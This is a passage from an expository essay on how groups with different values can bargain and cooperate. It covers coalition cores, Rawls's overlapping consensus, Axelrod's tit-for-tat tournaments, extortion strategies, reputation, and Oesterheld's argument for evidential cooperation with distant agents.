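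Powell also describes a case where peace is expensive. A country may have to pay for a large army indefinitely to deter its rival, and if this costs more than a war to remove the threat, the country may choose war. This weakens the claim that avoiding conflict always saves money. Rival lobbies that agree to a truce but keep their full staff in case it breaks down will save very little.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ends in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. So Fearon's model is more useful for understanding what makes fighting more or less likely than for predicting whether two particular groups will fight.

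### Coalitions that nobody wants to leave

An agreement among three or more groups has to satisfy each group and any smaller set of them that could leave together. Tomasik notes that even if every faction would gain from a compromise over the far future, some might gain more by making a separate deal with each other.

Game theorists assign each coalition a worth, the total its members can obtain by themselves and divide as they like. The core is the set of divisions of the full total that no coalition can improve on for all of its members by leaving. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* express this as an inequality. If *v*(*S*) is the worth of coalition *S* and *x*(*S*) is the sum of its members' shares, then a division of the full total is in the core if *x*(*S*) ≥ *v*(*S*) for every coalition.

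Sometimes no division passes this test. Suppose three equally large parties on a city council have 100 to spend on the causes they care about, and any two can outvote the third. If they share the money equally, two of them can exclude the third and take 50 each. The excluded party can then offer one of the others 60 and keep 40, which leaves the remaining party with nothing and a reason to make a new offer. To prevent this, every pair would need at least 100 between them, so the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 300. But they add up to only 200, because each party belongs to two pairs and its share is counted twice.

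Now suppose three campaign groups have to raise the money themselves. A joint appeal by all three raises 100, an appeal by any two raises 60, and a group working alone raises nothing. If they share the 100 equally, any two groups together get about 67, which is more than the 60 they could raise without the third, so nobody gains by leaving.

Other divisions would last too. No group can keep more than 40, because the other two could drop it and the total would fall by only 40. Airiau's *Cooperative Games* uses this limit to show when a stable division exists. Each group can have at most 100 minus what the other two could raise, and the three limits have to add up to at least 100. A stable division therefore exists only if a pair can raise no more than two-thirds of the total.

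| Any pair can raise | Stable share for each group |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 60 | 20 to 40 |
| 66⅔ | exactly 33⅓ |
| 80 | none |

If any two groups can raise 60 together, even the worst-off group gets at least 20, because it could otherwise persuade one of the others to leave with it. The option to leave protects each group's share, but if leaving becomes too attractive for everyone, the coalition of three can't last.

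The larger group is therefore worth keeping together when a minority brings money, votes or skills that the others cannot replace. If the minority only takes a share of a fixed budget, the majority does better without it. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, reaches a similar result for players who cannot make payments to one another. If the game satisfies a condition that guarantees a stable division, all three players form a coalition together, except when they are indifferent. If there is no stable division, only a coalition of two can form.

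A majority that excludes a minority may later regret it. On the city council, each member of a winning pair gets 50 this year but could easily be excluded next year. If the three parties can bind themselves in advance, they may prefer a rule that always gives each a third. Each party would get the same amount on average, and one that dislikes risk would rather get that amount every year.

### Truces and shared principles

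An agreement based on the balance of power may not survive a change in that balance. For example, two churches might have an even chance of winning a fight for control of a city. Control is worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. They agree to share the city's schools and public money equally, which is worth 50 to each. If one church grows until it would win 55% of the time, fighting is worth 45 to it, so it keeps the agreement. If it would win 80% of the time, fighting is worth 70, and its members need some other reason to keep the agreement.

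Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, uses the term "modus vivendi" for an agreement that rests only on personal or group interests. He thinks even a well-designed constitution cannot make such an agreement secure, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He contrasts his approach with that of Thomas Hobbes, who saw England divided by religion and class and appealed to the one thing he thought everyone shared, a wish to stay alive and live comfortably.

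In what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice because they think those principles are right. Two churches, for example, might each find reasons in their own religion to give the other's members equal rights. The commentary *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* explains that, on Rawls's view, this support does not depend on who has more power, so the larger church would keep respecting those rights even when it could win a fight.

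Rawls thinks that free societies will always contain conflicting views of what makes life worthwhile, and that a government could only make everyone share one view through oppression. He also admits that an overlapping consensus is sometimes impossible until people change some of their deepest beliefs.

Shared principles could reduce the danger of a preventive attack. If a growing church's members would think it wrong to exploit their new strength, and a rival church knows this, the rival has less reason to attack early. But a church that planned to break its word would claim to hold the same principles, so its rivals need better evidence, such as a record of keeping promises when breaking them would have benefited it.

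The agreement Rawls has in mind is also fairly narrow, since it concerns a society's main political, social and economic institutions. It might require members of one church to grant members of a rival church freedom of worship and an equal vote, but not to help them win converts. Tomasik's compromises go further because they give each side some of what it wants for the world.

### Groups too weak to fight or leave

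A group that is certain to lose a fight can still get something if the stronger side would suffer losses in defeating it. If the stronger side would lose 10 units of value by fighting and winning, it should be willing to give up as much as 10 to avoid the fight. The weaker side would settle for nothing, because fighting would only make it worse off. They could agree on any amount from 0 to 10, and a stronger side able to make a final offer would give almost nothing. If the stronger side would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to offer anything.

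This helps explain why some groups fight wars they expect to lose. Fearon suggests that the Finns fought the Soviet Union and the Chechens fought Russia partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. Such a reputation can win concessions later, but a group has to suffer a great deal to earn it.

A group with a small chance of winning is in a much better position. Tomasik returns to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists and supposes that the ecologists now have an 80% chance of controlling the future. If they fight, the ecologists expect 80 and the welfarists expect 20. He then applies the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the compromise that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. On his curve, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that such bargains depend on power, whatever people think is fair.

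Coalitions can be harsher, leaving some members with nothing. In an example from Indian Institute of Science lecture notes, three players can obtain 300 together. If two of them can obtain all 300 without the third, the third gets nothing in every stable division. Even a useful group can get nothing if another could take its place. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes four parties dividing $100 million under a rule that requires an 80% majority. Parties A and B are indispensable, but they need only one of C and D. A and B keep all the money in every stable division, because C and D can undercut each other.

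The core tests only for stability and, as Airiau puts it, "may not be fair". Another rule, the Shapley value, gives each party the average amount it adds when the parties join in a random order. Under this rule, C and D would each get one-twelfth of the money, about $8.3 million. But A, B and C could then drop D and divide its share among themselves. Even the Shapley value gives nothing to a party that adds nothing to any coalition and can get nothing alone.

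Farm animals and people not yet born cannot threaten anyone or leave an agreement. They benefit from these bargains only if someone with power cares about them, as Anna does about hens, or if the stronger groups accept principles that protect them. Agents in a part of the universe that nobody here can reach are in an even weaker position. They cannot make a fight here more damaging or add anything to a coalition, so neither avoiding conflict nor holding coalitions together gives anyone on Earth a reason to help their values.

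## Repeated dealings, reputation and norms

Two groups with no shared principles or signed agreement may still cooperate if they expect to keep dealing with each other. In the summer of 1915, a soldier on the western front observed that it would be "child's play" to shell the road behind the enemy's trenches, which ration wagons and water carts had to use. His side mostly left the road alone, because the enemy would respond by cutting off their rations too. As the political scientist Robert Axelrod explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, such truces were possible because the same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate against the people who had broken the truce. The soldiers had no sympathy for the other side's aims, and they were disobeying their own commanders.

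### How much the next fair has to matter

Suppose the university holds its fair every year, and the Emacs and Vi clubs both follow a harsh rule. Each club helps to organise the fair until the other fails to, then stays at its own booth for good. Let δ be the weight a club gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. If there is a 90% chance of another fair, and a club values a signup next year at 95% of a signup now, δ is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

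If the Emacs club always organises, it gets 10 every year, which is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

If it stays at its booth this year, it gets 20 now and 7.5 every year afterwards, which is worth

20 + 7.5δ/(1 − δ).

Organising is at least as good when 10 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 7.5δ, which means δ ≥ 10/12.5 = 0.8. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition is

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*),

where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection.

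When fairs repeat, organising one costs a club 10 and secures help worth 12.5 a year later, so the next fair must count at least 0.8 times as much as the present one. If the clubs care equally about every year, they need at least a four in five chance of another fair each time, which means an average of at least five fairs. The threshold is the same as for the one-time fair because the costs and benefits are the same.

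The more the clubs dislike each other, the longer the future they need to sustain cooperation. If each counts a rival's signup as a loss of *w*, the threshold is (5 + 10*w*)/(10 + 5*w*). This is 0.5 if they are indifferent to each other's signups, about 0.91 if *w* is three-quarters, and 1 if *w* is 1, in which case no future is long enough.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the Vi club discovers a missed year only after the following fair, the Emacs club can take advantage of the Vi club twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.8, so δ must be at least about 0.89. Axelrod concludes that arms control agreements are stable only if each side can detect the other's violations soon enough.

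Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both clubs know which round is the last. If the university announces that the tenth fair will be the last, neither club has a reason to organise it. Both can foresee this, so neither has anything to lose by skipping the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier fair. Retaliation therefore protects a club only if it can see what its rival did, can withhold something in response, and does not know which fair is the last.

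### Many possible arrangements

When δ is above 0.8, the clubs can cooperate, but they may not. If the Vi club will stay at its booth whatever happens, the Emacs club should stay at its own. So however long the future is, permanent neglect is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither club can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

The clubs could also settle into an unequal arrangement. Suppose the Vi club organises every year while the Emacs club takes every tenth year off. The Emacs club then averages 11 a year and the Vi club 8.75. Both do better than the 7.5 they would get from permanent neglect, so the Vi club has reason to accept this if both clubs care enough about later years. The Emacs club could take almost one year in five off and still leave the Vi club better off than under permanent neglect. This is an instance of the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players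 can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each more than it could guarantee itself.

So a group cannot predict what its rival will do just from knowing that they will deal with each other many more times, and if it helps first, its effort may be wasted. It can limit the loss by helping once and then copying whatever its rival did last time. Against a Vi club that never organises, an Emacs club using this rule gives up 10 at the first fair and nothing afterwards.

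### Axelrod's tournaments

This rule, called tit for tat, became famous through a contest that Axelrod described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He asked experts in game theory to write programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 14 entries played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. On each move, two programs that both cooperated got 3 points each, and two that both defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Two programs that always cooperated with each other therefore got 600 points each per match.

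Tit for tat was the simplest entry, and it won with an average of 504. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full scores. The eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Tit for tat won by getting good results for both sides. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after its opponent has.

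Axelrod held a second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants knew the results of the first, but this time they did not know how long each match would last. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod advised players not to envy the other player's score, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever. To his surprise, prompt retaliation worked better than slow retaliation, because a player who gets away with defecting learns that defecting works.

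The tournament scores also show how cooperation could start among people who mostly defect. Over 200 moves, two constant defectors get 200 points each. Tit for tat gets 199 against a constant defector, because it cooperates on the first move, and 600 against another tit for tat. A single newcomer playing tit for tat would do slightly worse than the defectors, but a few newcomers would do better than them if just over one in 400 of the newcomers' matches were with each other.

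Later work gives stronger support to the advice never to defect first than to tit for tat. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 possible draws, tit for tat won only 11% of the time, while one rival won 30% and another about 25%. But together, the eight programs that never defected first won 99.7% of the time.

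In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code for the second tournament working again and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, which originally finished third, won 31%, so with different luck it might have become the famous strategy instead.

Axelrod's conditions were also very favourable to cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation requires δ to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The announced chance of a match ending after each move was about a third of one percent, so δ was above 0.99. Few campaign groups meet so often or can be so sure of meeting again.

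### Mistakes and short matches

Tit for tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose both clubs use it, and one year the Emacs volunteers miss the planning meeting and work on their booth instead. The next year the Vi club retaliates while the Emacs club organises. The year after that they swap places, and they keep alternating indefinitely. Each club then averages 8.75 instead of 10, and a second mistake could leave them both working on their booths. Something similar happened in Axelrod's first tournament when tit for tat met Joss, a program that copied its opponent but sometimes defected without provocation. They scored 225 and 230 out of a possible 600.

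A club can break the cycle by sometimes overlooking a lapse, but if it does this too often, its rival will take advantage. Suppose δ is 0.95. If the Vi club skips a year, it saves 10 but risks losing help worth 12.5 × 0.95 ≈ 11.9 the next year. This risk deters it only if the Emacs club forgives fewer than about 16% of lapses.

When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat dropped from first place to below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. His program mostly plays tit for tat, but it can escape cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile.

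They also ran a tournament without mistakes among 272 strategies, most of them newer. Borufsen's strategy placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the strategies above it were developed with machine learning, and they cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the developers had trained these programs against many of the strategies they would later face.

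*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies across about 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament. It still supports Axelrod's rule against defecting first when matches are long and mistakes are rare, but rejects two of his other rules because the winners were often clever and a little envious. Winners also tended to cooperate about as much as the average player around them, so how much a strategy should cooperate depends on the other players.

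Cooperators do especially badly in short matches. Two players who both use permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation under Axelrod's payoffs even if each move has a 50% chance of being the last. Yet in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), Glynatsi and Knight found that defecting strategies already dominated when this chance reached 10%. The condition on δ shows when two players who are already cooperating have no reason to stop. A player who meets a mixture of strangers may need much longer matches to make up for its losses to the defectors among them.

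### Extortion

A player who retaliates can also use the threat to demand more than an equal share. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the previous move can force a fixed relationship between the two scores. For example, she can make sure that her gain over mutual defection is three times her opponent's:

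*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1),

where *s*ₓ is her average score per move and *s*ᵧ is his. She does this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only she did, 7/26 after only he did, and 0 after both defected.

Her opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. He then averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation. If he understands what she is doing, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, but this lowers his own score too, and it achieves nothing if she never changes her strategy.

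Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against programs, without telling them what they were playing against. The students cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7% of the time with generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students who withheld cooperation from strongly extortionate programs lost about 1.1 cents a round for every 2.9 cents they cost the program.

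People do not always resist extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps they saw no point in teaching a machine fairness. Extortion also earns more when the extortioner can replace the victim. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had the power to replace a partner. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1. A small movement that needs a large ally more than the ally needs it should expect similar treatment.

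### When other people hear about it

A group may have reason to help a rival it will never meet again, because others may hear about it and later help the group in return. This is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose the Emacs club shares each year's fair with a different club, and every club helps those it has heard nothing bad about. Not organising the fair one year saves the Emacs club 10 but loses it 12.5*q*δ on average, where *q* is the probability that the next club hears about it. Organising is therefore worthwhile only if *q*δ is at least 0.8. If δ is 0.9, news of a missed year has to reach about nine clubs in ten.

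Favours that require little sacrifice depend much less on gossip. If the giver loses 1 by doing a favour and a group gains 10 from receiving a similar one, *q*δ has to be only 0.1. This is a good reason to follow Tomasik's advice to help when the sacrifice is small, since such help can benefit the giver even if most of it goes unnoticed.

A group that refuses to help a known defector looks like a defector itself to anyone who hears only about the refusal. For reputation to work well, people also need to know why the group refused.

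In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that feelings such as gratitude and loyalty make people's commitments credible. The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise. This is evidence that people reciprocate a partner's behaviour, though it does not show that bystanders would reward cooperation.

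If enough people expect cooperation, it can become a norm that groups follow without working out who might repay them. Tomasik gives the example of the Nonproliferation Treaty. Many formerly reluctant states joined it in the 1980s and 1990s as renouncing nuclear weapons came to seem the right thing to do.

### Considerateness

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt apply this reasoning to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, in *Considering Considerateness* (2017). They call someone considerate if the way she would treat people in person depends notably on how they would like her to treat them. Being friendly, honest and reliable usually does only a little good directly, but it improves her reputation and her community's, and makes people within and outside the community more willing to trust one another.

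Being considerate to someone is not the same as helping with their aims. An Emacs campaigner can be polite and honest with a Vi campaigner without helping Vi gain users. But considerateness makes such help easier to arrange, because moral trades depend on trust that no contract can fully replace.

Schubert and colleagues think members of a close community should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires, because one member's rudeness or dishonesty can harm everyone's work. They add that many people already suspect those who judge actions by their outcomes are callous and willing to break rules, so bad behaviour by effective altruists could discredit the whole approach. They reason about likely effects without measuring how large those effects are. Their case is also weaker for anyone who thinks the next few years matter most.

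They also accept that considerateness has drawbacks. Someone who answers every frivolous request will get more of them. They think it can be right to be less friendly or cooperative towards a person who behaves badly, preferably while saying why. But they would still be honest with her, since others would take dishonesty as a sign of how they treat everyone.

### Concessions that nobody returns

Tomasik warns that niceness sometimes fails. He cites Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans in Congress, which in his view repeatedly led Democrats to make concessions and get nothing back. He thinks a group in that situation should stop conceding and go on the offensive, and that groups with popular positions often do well by standing firm. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik recommends that people who want to reduce suffering offer compromise first and withdraw their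 help temporarily if others do not reciprocate.

Withdrawing help works less well in a large group. If ten clubs run the fair and one does nothing, the others cannot punish it by organising less without also hurting the clubs that did their share. Tomasik notes that turning defection into cooperation is much harder in such cases.

Bargaining takes time because the two sides have to negotiate, check that each has done its part, and work out whether the other side would have made a concession anyway. This is often easy with a favour from a business partner and hard with a policy change by a government or large organisation, because the effects of the policy change may be spread out and difficult to measure.

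For small exchanges, this overhead can exceed the benefit. The Emacs and Vi clubs each gain only 2.5 a year from cooperating. If each takes twenty minutes a year from its own booth to negotiate, each loses 5 signups. A club counts its rival's loss as a gain at half weight, so each is 2.5 worse off by its own standard, which cancels the gain from cooperating.

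## The argument from correlated decisions

The Emacs and Vi clubs can keep cooperating because each finds out what the other did and can respond to it. Hofstadter devised a game in which the players can't do this. In Oesterheld's simplified version, Hofstadter writes to 20 people and asks each to send back a C (cooperate) or a D (defect). A player who sends C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19. A player who sends D adds $5 to her own. They play only once, they can't talk to one another, and each cares only about her own winnings.

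If all 20 cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If they all defect, each gets $5. But a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C, however many of the others cooperate. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, and the standard advice is to defect.

Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of you, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. You would still get $5 more from D whatever the copies did, but they will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $38 each if you all cooperate and $5 each if you all defect. Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate, even if the copies differ from you in ways that don't affect their reasoning, such as being better at basketball. As differences in reasoning grow, your decision becomes weaker evidence about theirs. On this view, cooperating is worth giving up the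 $5 if it leads you to expect at least 2.5 more cooperators among the other 19, which is an increase of about 13 percentage points in each one's chance of cooperating.

Hofstadter thought rational players would reach the same decision even if they weren't copies of each other. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. If sound reasoning leads one player to cooperate, it should lead every other sound reasoner to cooperate too.

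Hofstadter played his game with 20 friends and colleagues he considered rational, yet 14 defected and six cooperated. With Oesterheld's payoffs, the defectors would have won $17 each and the cooperators $10. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, called it a "horrible dilemma" and reluctantly defected. Another player, Chris Morgan, cooperated because of a coin toss. Oesterheld prefers to base the argument on people deciding in similar ways, partly because there is rarely anyone who can vouch that everyone is rational.

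### From twenty players to a large universe

Oesterheld does not think he could predict with near certainty, from his own decision, how other recipients of a letter like Hofstadter's would decide. He applies the argument to distant agents instead, because there may be so many of them. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is very little left where you live. You can do 1 more unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy societies. Far away, an art lover has made her world about as interesting as it can be, but it is full of wars and suffering animals. She could relieve a lot of that suffering while giving up very little art. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help people like her is evidence that she will help people like you.

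The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. A correlation between your decision and someone else's can be a reason to cooperate, even if neither decision affects the other.
2. The universe contains a very large number of agents.
3. Some of them reason about such choices as you do but have different values.
4. They care about what happens in your part of the universe, and you care about what happens in theirs.
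5. Agents can work out roughly what the others value and can advance it, at a sacrifice small enough for everyone to gain.

### Correlations as reasons

Causal decision theorists reject the first premise. They agree that your copies will do whatever you do, but they judge a choice only by what it causes, and choosing C causes you only to lose $5. Evidential decision theorists judge a choice by what you should expect given that you make it, so they compare $38 with $5 and cooperate.

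Philosophers have mostly debated this using Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much more convincing than the case for it, but he disagrees with many of the people who have studied the question most.

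One worry about evidential reasoning is that it seems to give bad medical advice. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and the habit of chewing gum:

| | Has the gene | Does not have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
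| **Does not chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. But chewing it is a sign of having the gene, so someone who acts on correlations might refuse the gum and make her death more likely. Cooperating because it is evidence that other players will cooperate too looks like the same mistake.

Oesterheld replies first that in the gum example a gene influences the decision, whereas two agents with the same way of deciding reach the same answer because they are working through the same problem. Several decision theories treat these cases differently, so people who accept them can chew gum and still cooperate with their copies. He also argues that evidential decision theorists may be free to chew. The people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who decides on the basis of the study can no longer learn much about her genes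 from her decision, just as wet grass is little evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on.

The second reply could also weaken the case for superrationality. If knowing your motives can remove the correlation between chewing gum and having the gene, it might also remove the correlation between your decision and a stranger's. A copy of you would have the same motives, so the correlation with her decision would remain, but most of the agents worth trading with are not copies.

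Causal decision theory gives odd advice of its own. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred 2024), a list of objections and answers, describes an example by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A buyer who follows causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed. He knows that at least one box contains $3, so he will value one of the boxes at $1.50 or more on average and buy it. But there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left that box empty, so it is worth only 75 cents on average. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, he will pay, because he expects to lose 25 cents on average otherwise. He could have kept all his money by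 buying nothing.

A causal decision theorist can also have reason to turn herself into a cooperator. If she knows that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, she can cause them all to cooperate by committing herself today. She can't do this with distant agents, because they won't be copied from her future self and her commitment has no causal effect on them. Oesterheld thinks she could reach a weaker form of multiverse-wide cooperation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because she could then commit before the branches split.

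No experiment can settle the dispute, because it is about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. If you cooperate with your copies and win $38, a causal decision theorist will say that they would have cooperated anyway and that you could have won $43 by not cooperating.

Nguyen and Aldred cite an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues that more is at stake if evidential decision theory is right, because your choice then bears on a vast number of other choices. Even someone who thinks the theory is probably wrong might therefore follow it and act on correlations. But Nguyen and Aldred think someone who is almost certain of causal decision theory could fairly object to letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide everything she does.

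### How many agents there are

The second premise has much more support. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 described an infinite universe as the simplest and most popular model. There could also be very many agents if the universe expands and collapses in endless cycles, if inflation keeps producing new universes, or if the many-worlds interpretation is true. In informal polls, between 10% and 50% of physicists have accepted many worlds. The premise needs only one of these theories to be right.

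Oesterheld adds that even a 50% chance of a very large universe may be enough, because in a large universe your decision is evidence about far more agents. This depends on what you value. Someone who wants to raise average welfare has more influence on the average if there are few other people, so she might reasonably act as though the universe were small.

If the universe is infinite, infinitely many agents may already help your values, and on a simple count ten million more would add nothing to the total. Nguyen and Aldred answer that this is a problem for anyone who wants to improve an infinite world, whether or not they care about correlated decisions. More help is still better under some ways of comparing infinite worlds, though none of them is fully satisfactory. The most extreme view, that every possible world exists, seems to leave no reason to do anything because, as Oesterheld points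 out, everything would then happen somewhere whatever anyone did.

### The same reasoning with different values

If good reasoners all ended up with the same values, they would have nothing to trade. Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, expect any rational agent who investigates morality to discover and accept these facts.

Oesterheld replies that decision theory is about achieving goals, whatever they are. He imagines 20 sadists playing Hofstadter's game to win hours in which they can torture someone. Each has the same reason to cooperate as a player who wants money, though it would be morally far better if they all defected. He also mentions that Yudkowsky and Tomasik both think decisions should take more than causes into account but have quite different values.

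This makes it plausible that some agents reason alike but want different things. It doesn't show how common such agents are or how strongly their decisions correlate. Oesterheld expects agents' values to be somewhat correlated with how they make decisions, but thinks it very unlikely that this correlation is strong enough to undermine the argument.

### Caring about distant places

Many people care little about what happens far away. They would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but give only small amounts to charities that save children abroad. Many also think morality is mainly about how they themselves should act. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 23.6% of philosophers said they judge actions by their consequences, while 44.1% preferred an ethics based on duties or character.

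These people may still have something to gain. Someone who refuses to lie usually also dislikes others lying, and a distant agent could encourage honesty where that agent lives. Oesterheld thinks most people's values include some concern of this kind. The argument works as long as enough agents take part, even if some don't. But it gives a reader who cares about nothing beyond her reach no reason to help anyone, because distant agents trying to help her values would achieve nothing she wants.

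### Knowing what to do for them

Even an agent who cares about distant places has to know what the others want. Yudkowsky argues that this could be very difficult, because a small error about someone's values can ruin the result. He imagines a mind that understands everything people value except their dislike of boredom, and so repeats a single wonderful experience forever. Oesterheld agrees that human values are complicated but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates. A world of repetitive happiness might be dull, but it would be much better than a world full of suffering. People also regularly help one another, though few could describe even their own values in detail. To learn what others value, Oesterheld suggests looking at how evolution and culture shape moral views.

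It is also unclear what counts as cooperating. Hofstadter's players all choose between C and D, but agents in different worlds have different options. Nguyen and Aldred give an example in which a distant agent can give up $1 so that you get $10, and you can send her any amount of money you like. It is not obvious which amount would make her most likely to give up the $1. The two of you may not even agree on what counts as doing nothing. Oesterheld hopes to avoid part of this problem by having everyone aim at the same compromise between their values. Each agent then needs to work out only what the compromise requires in her own situation.

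In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests comparing more general decisions, such as deciding to be more inclined to help value systems whose supporters probably correlate with you. An art lover and someone trying to reduce suffering could both make that decision, though they would then act very differently. Nguyen and Aldred similarly imagine agents committing to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone they are cooperating with. This assumes that such commitments are possible, and that agents with different values are in similar enough positions when they consider making one.

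### Why the argument is weak on Earth

Oesterheld thinks the argument works less well for neighbours than for strangers in other galaxies, mainly because people on Earth know too much about one another.

He illustrates this with a devious postal worker. You take a postcard marked C to the post office, where a clerk recognises Hofstadter's game. The staff have read players' cards for years and can now predict their choices almost perfectly. The clerk tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect, then hands back your card so you can change it. If you believe her, your own decision is no longer much evidence about anyone else's. You can expect $2 if you cooperate and $7 if you defect, so you switch to defecting.

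The clerk has told all the other players much the same thing, and they have changed their answers for the same reason. Telling everyone that all the others were cooperating would not have helped, because each would still have done better by defecting. Each player would like to know what the others will do, but they all end up poorer when everybody knows. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

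People rarely have a clerk to tell them what others will do, but they have experience, gossip and a fair understanding of human psychology. After watching the Vi club for five years, an Emacs campaigner learns very little more about it from another decision of her own.

The number of players matters too. If your cooperation makes each of the other 19 players only 1% more likely to cooperate, you give up $5 for an average gain of 38 cents. On Earth, you can also usually rely on repeated dealings and reputation instead of correlated decisions. Oesterheld adds that you learn nothing about people who reject superrational reasons by acting on such reasons yourself. If the other 19 players all make fun of superrationality, cooperating on superrational grounds gives you no reason to expect the same from them.

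### Acting as if you did not know

Players may be able to keep cooperating after hearing the clerk's prediction. If they had all committed beforehand to cooperate whatever she told them, she would have had no bad news to give. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, so it would cooperate in the post office even if it had never made an explicit commitment.

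Oesterheld gives another example in which knowledge gets in the way. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average. But the coin has landed tails, and he is asking for your $100. An updateless agent pays. To many people this seems absurd, because by then she knows that she will get nothing for her money. Oesterheld's defence is that she would have wanted to commit to paying before the toss, and that someone who had been reasoning correctly all along would already be the kind of person who pays.

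This matters for distant cooperation because some of the other agents may know a lot about us. Nguyen and Aldred consider superintelligent systems that already know everything people on Earth will do, so their own decisions no longer give them evidence about ours. Nguyen and Aldred think updatelessness might help. They also suggest that anyone who takes the argument seriously may have to ask when to stop learning about other civilisations. If updatelessness is a mistake, learning more could leave fewer agents worth cooperating with.

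### Weak correlations and negative ones

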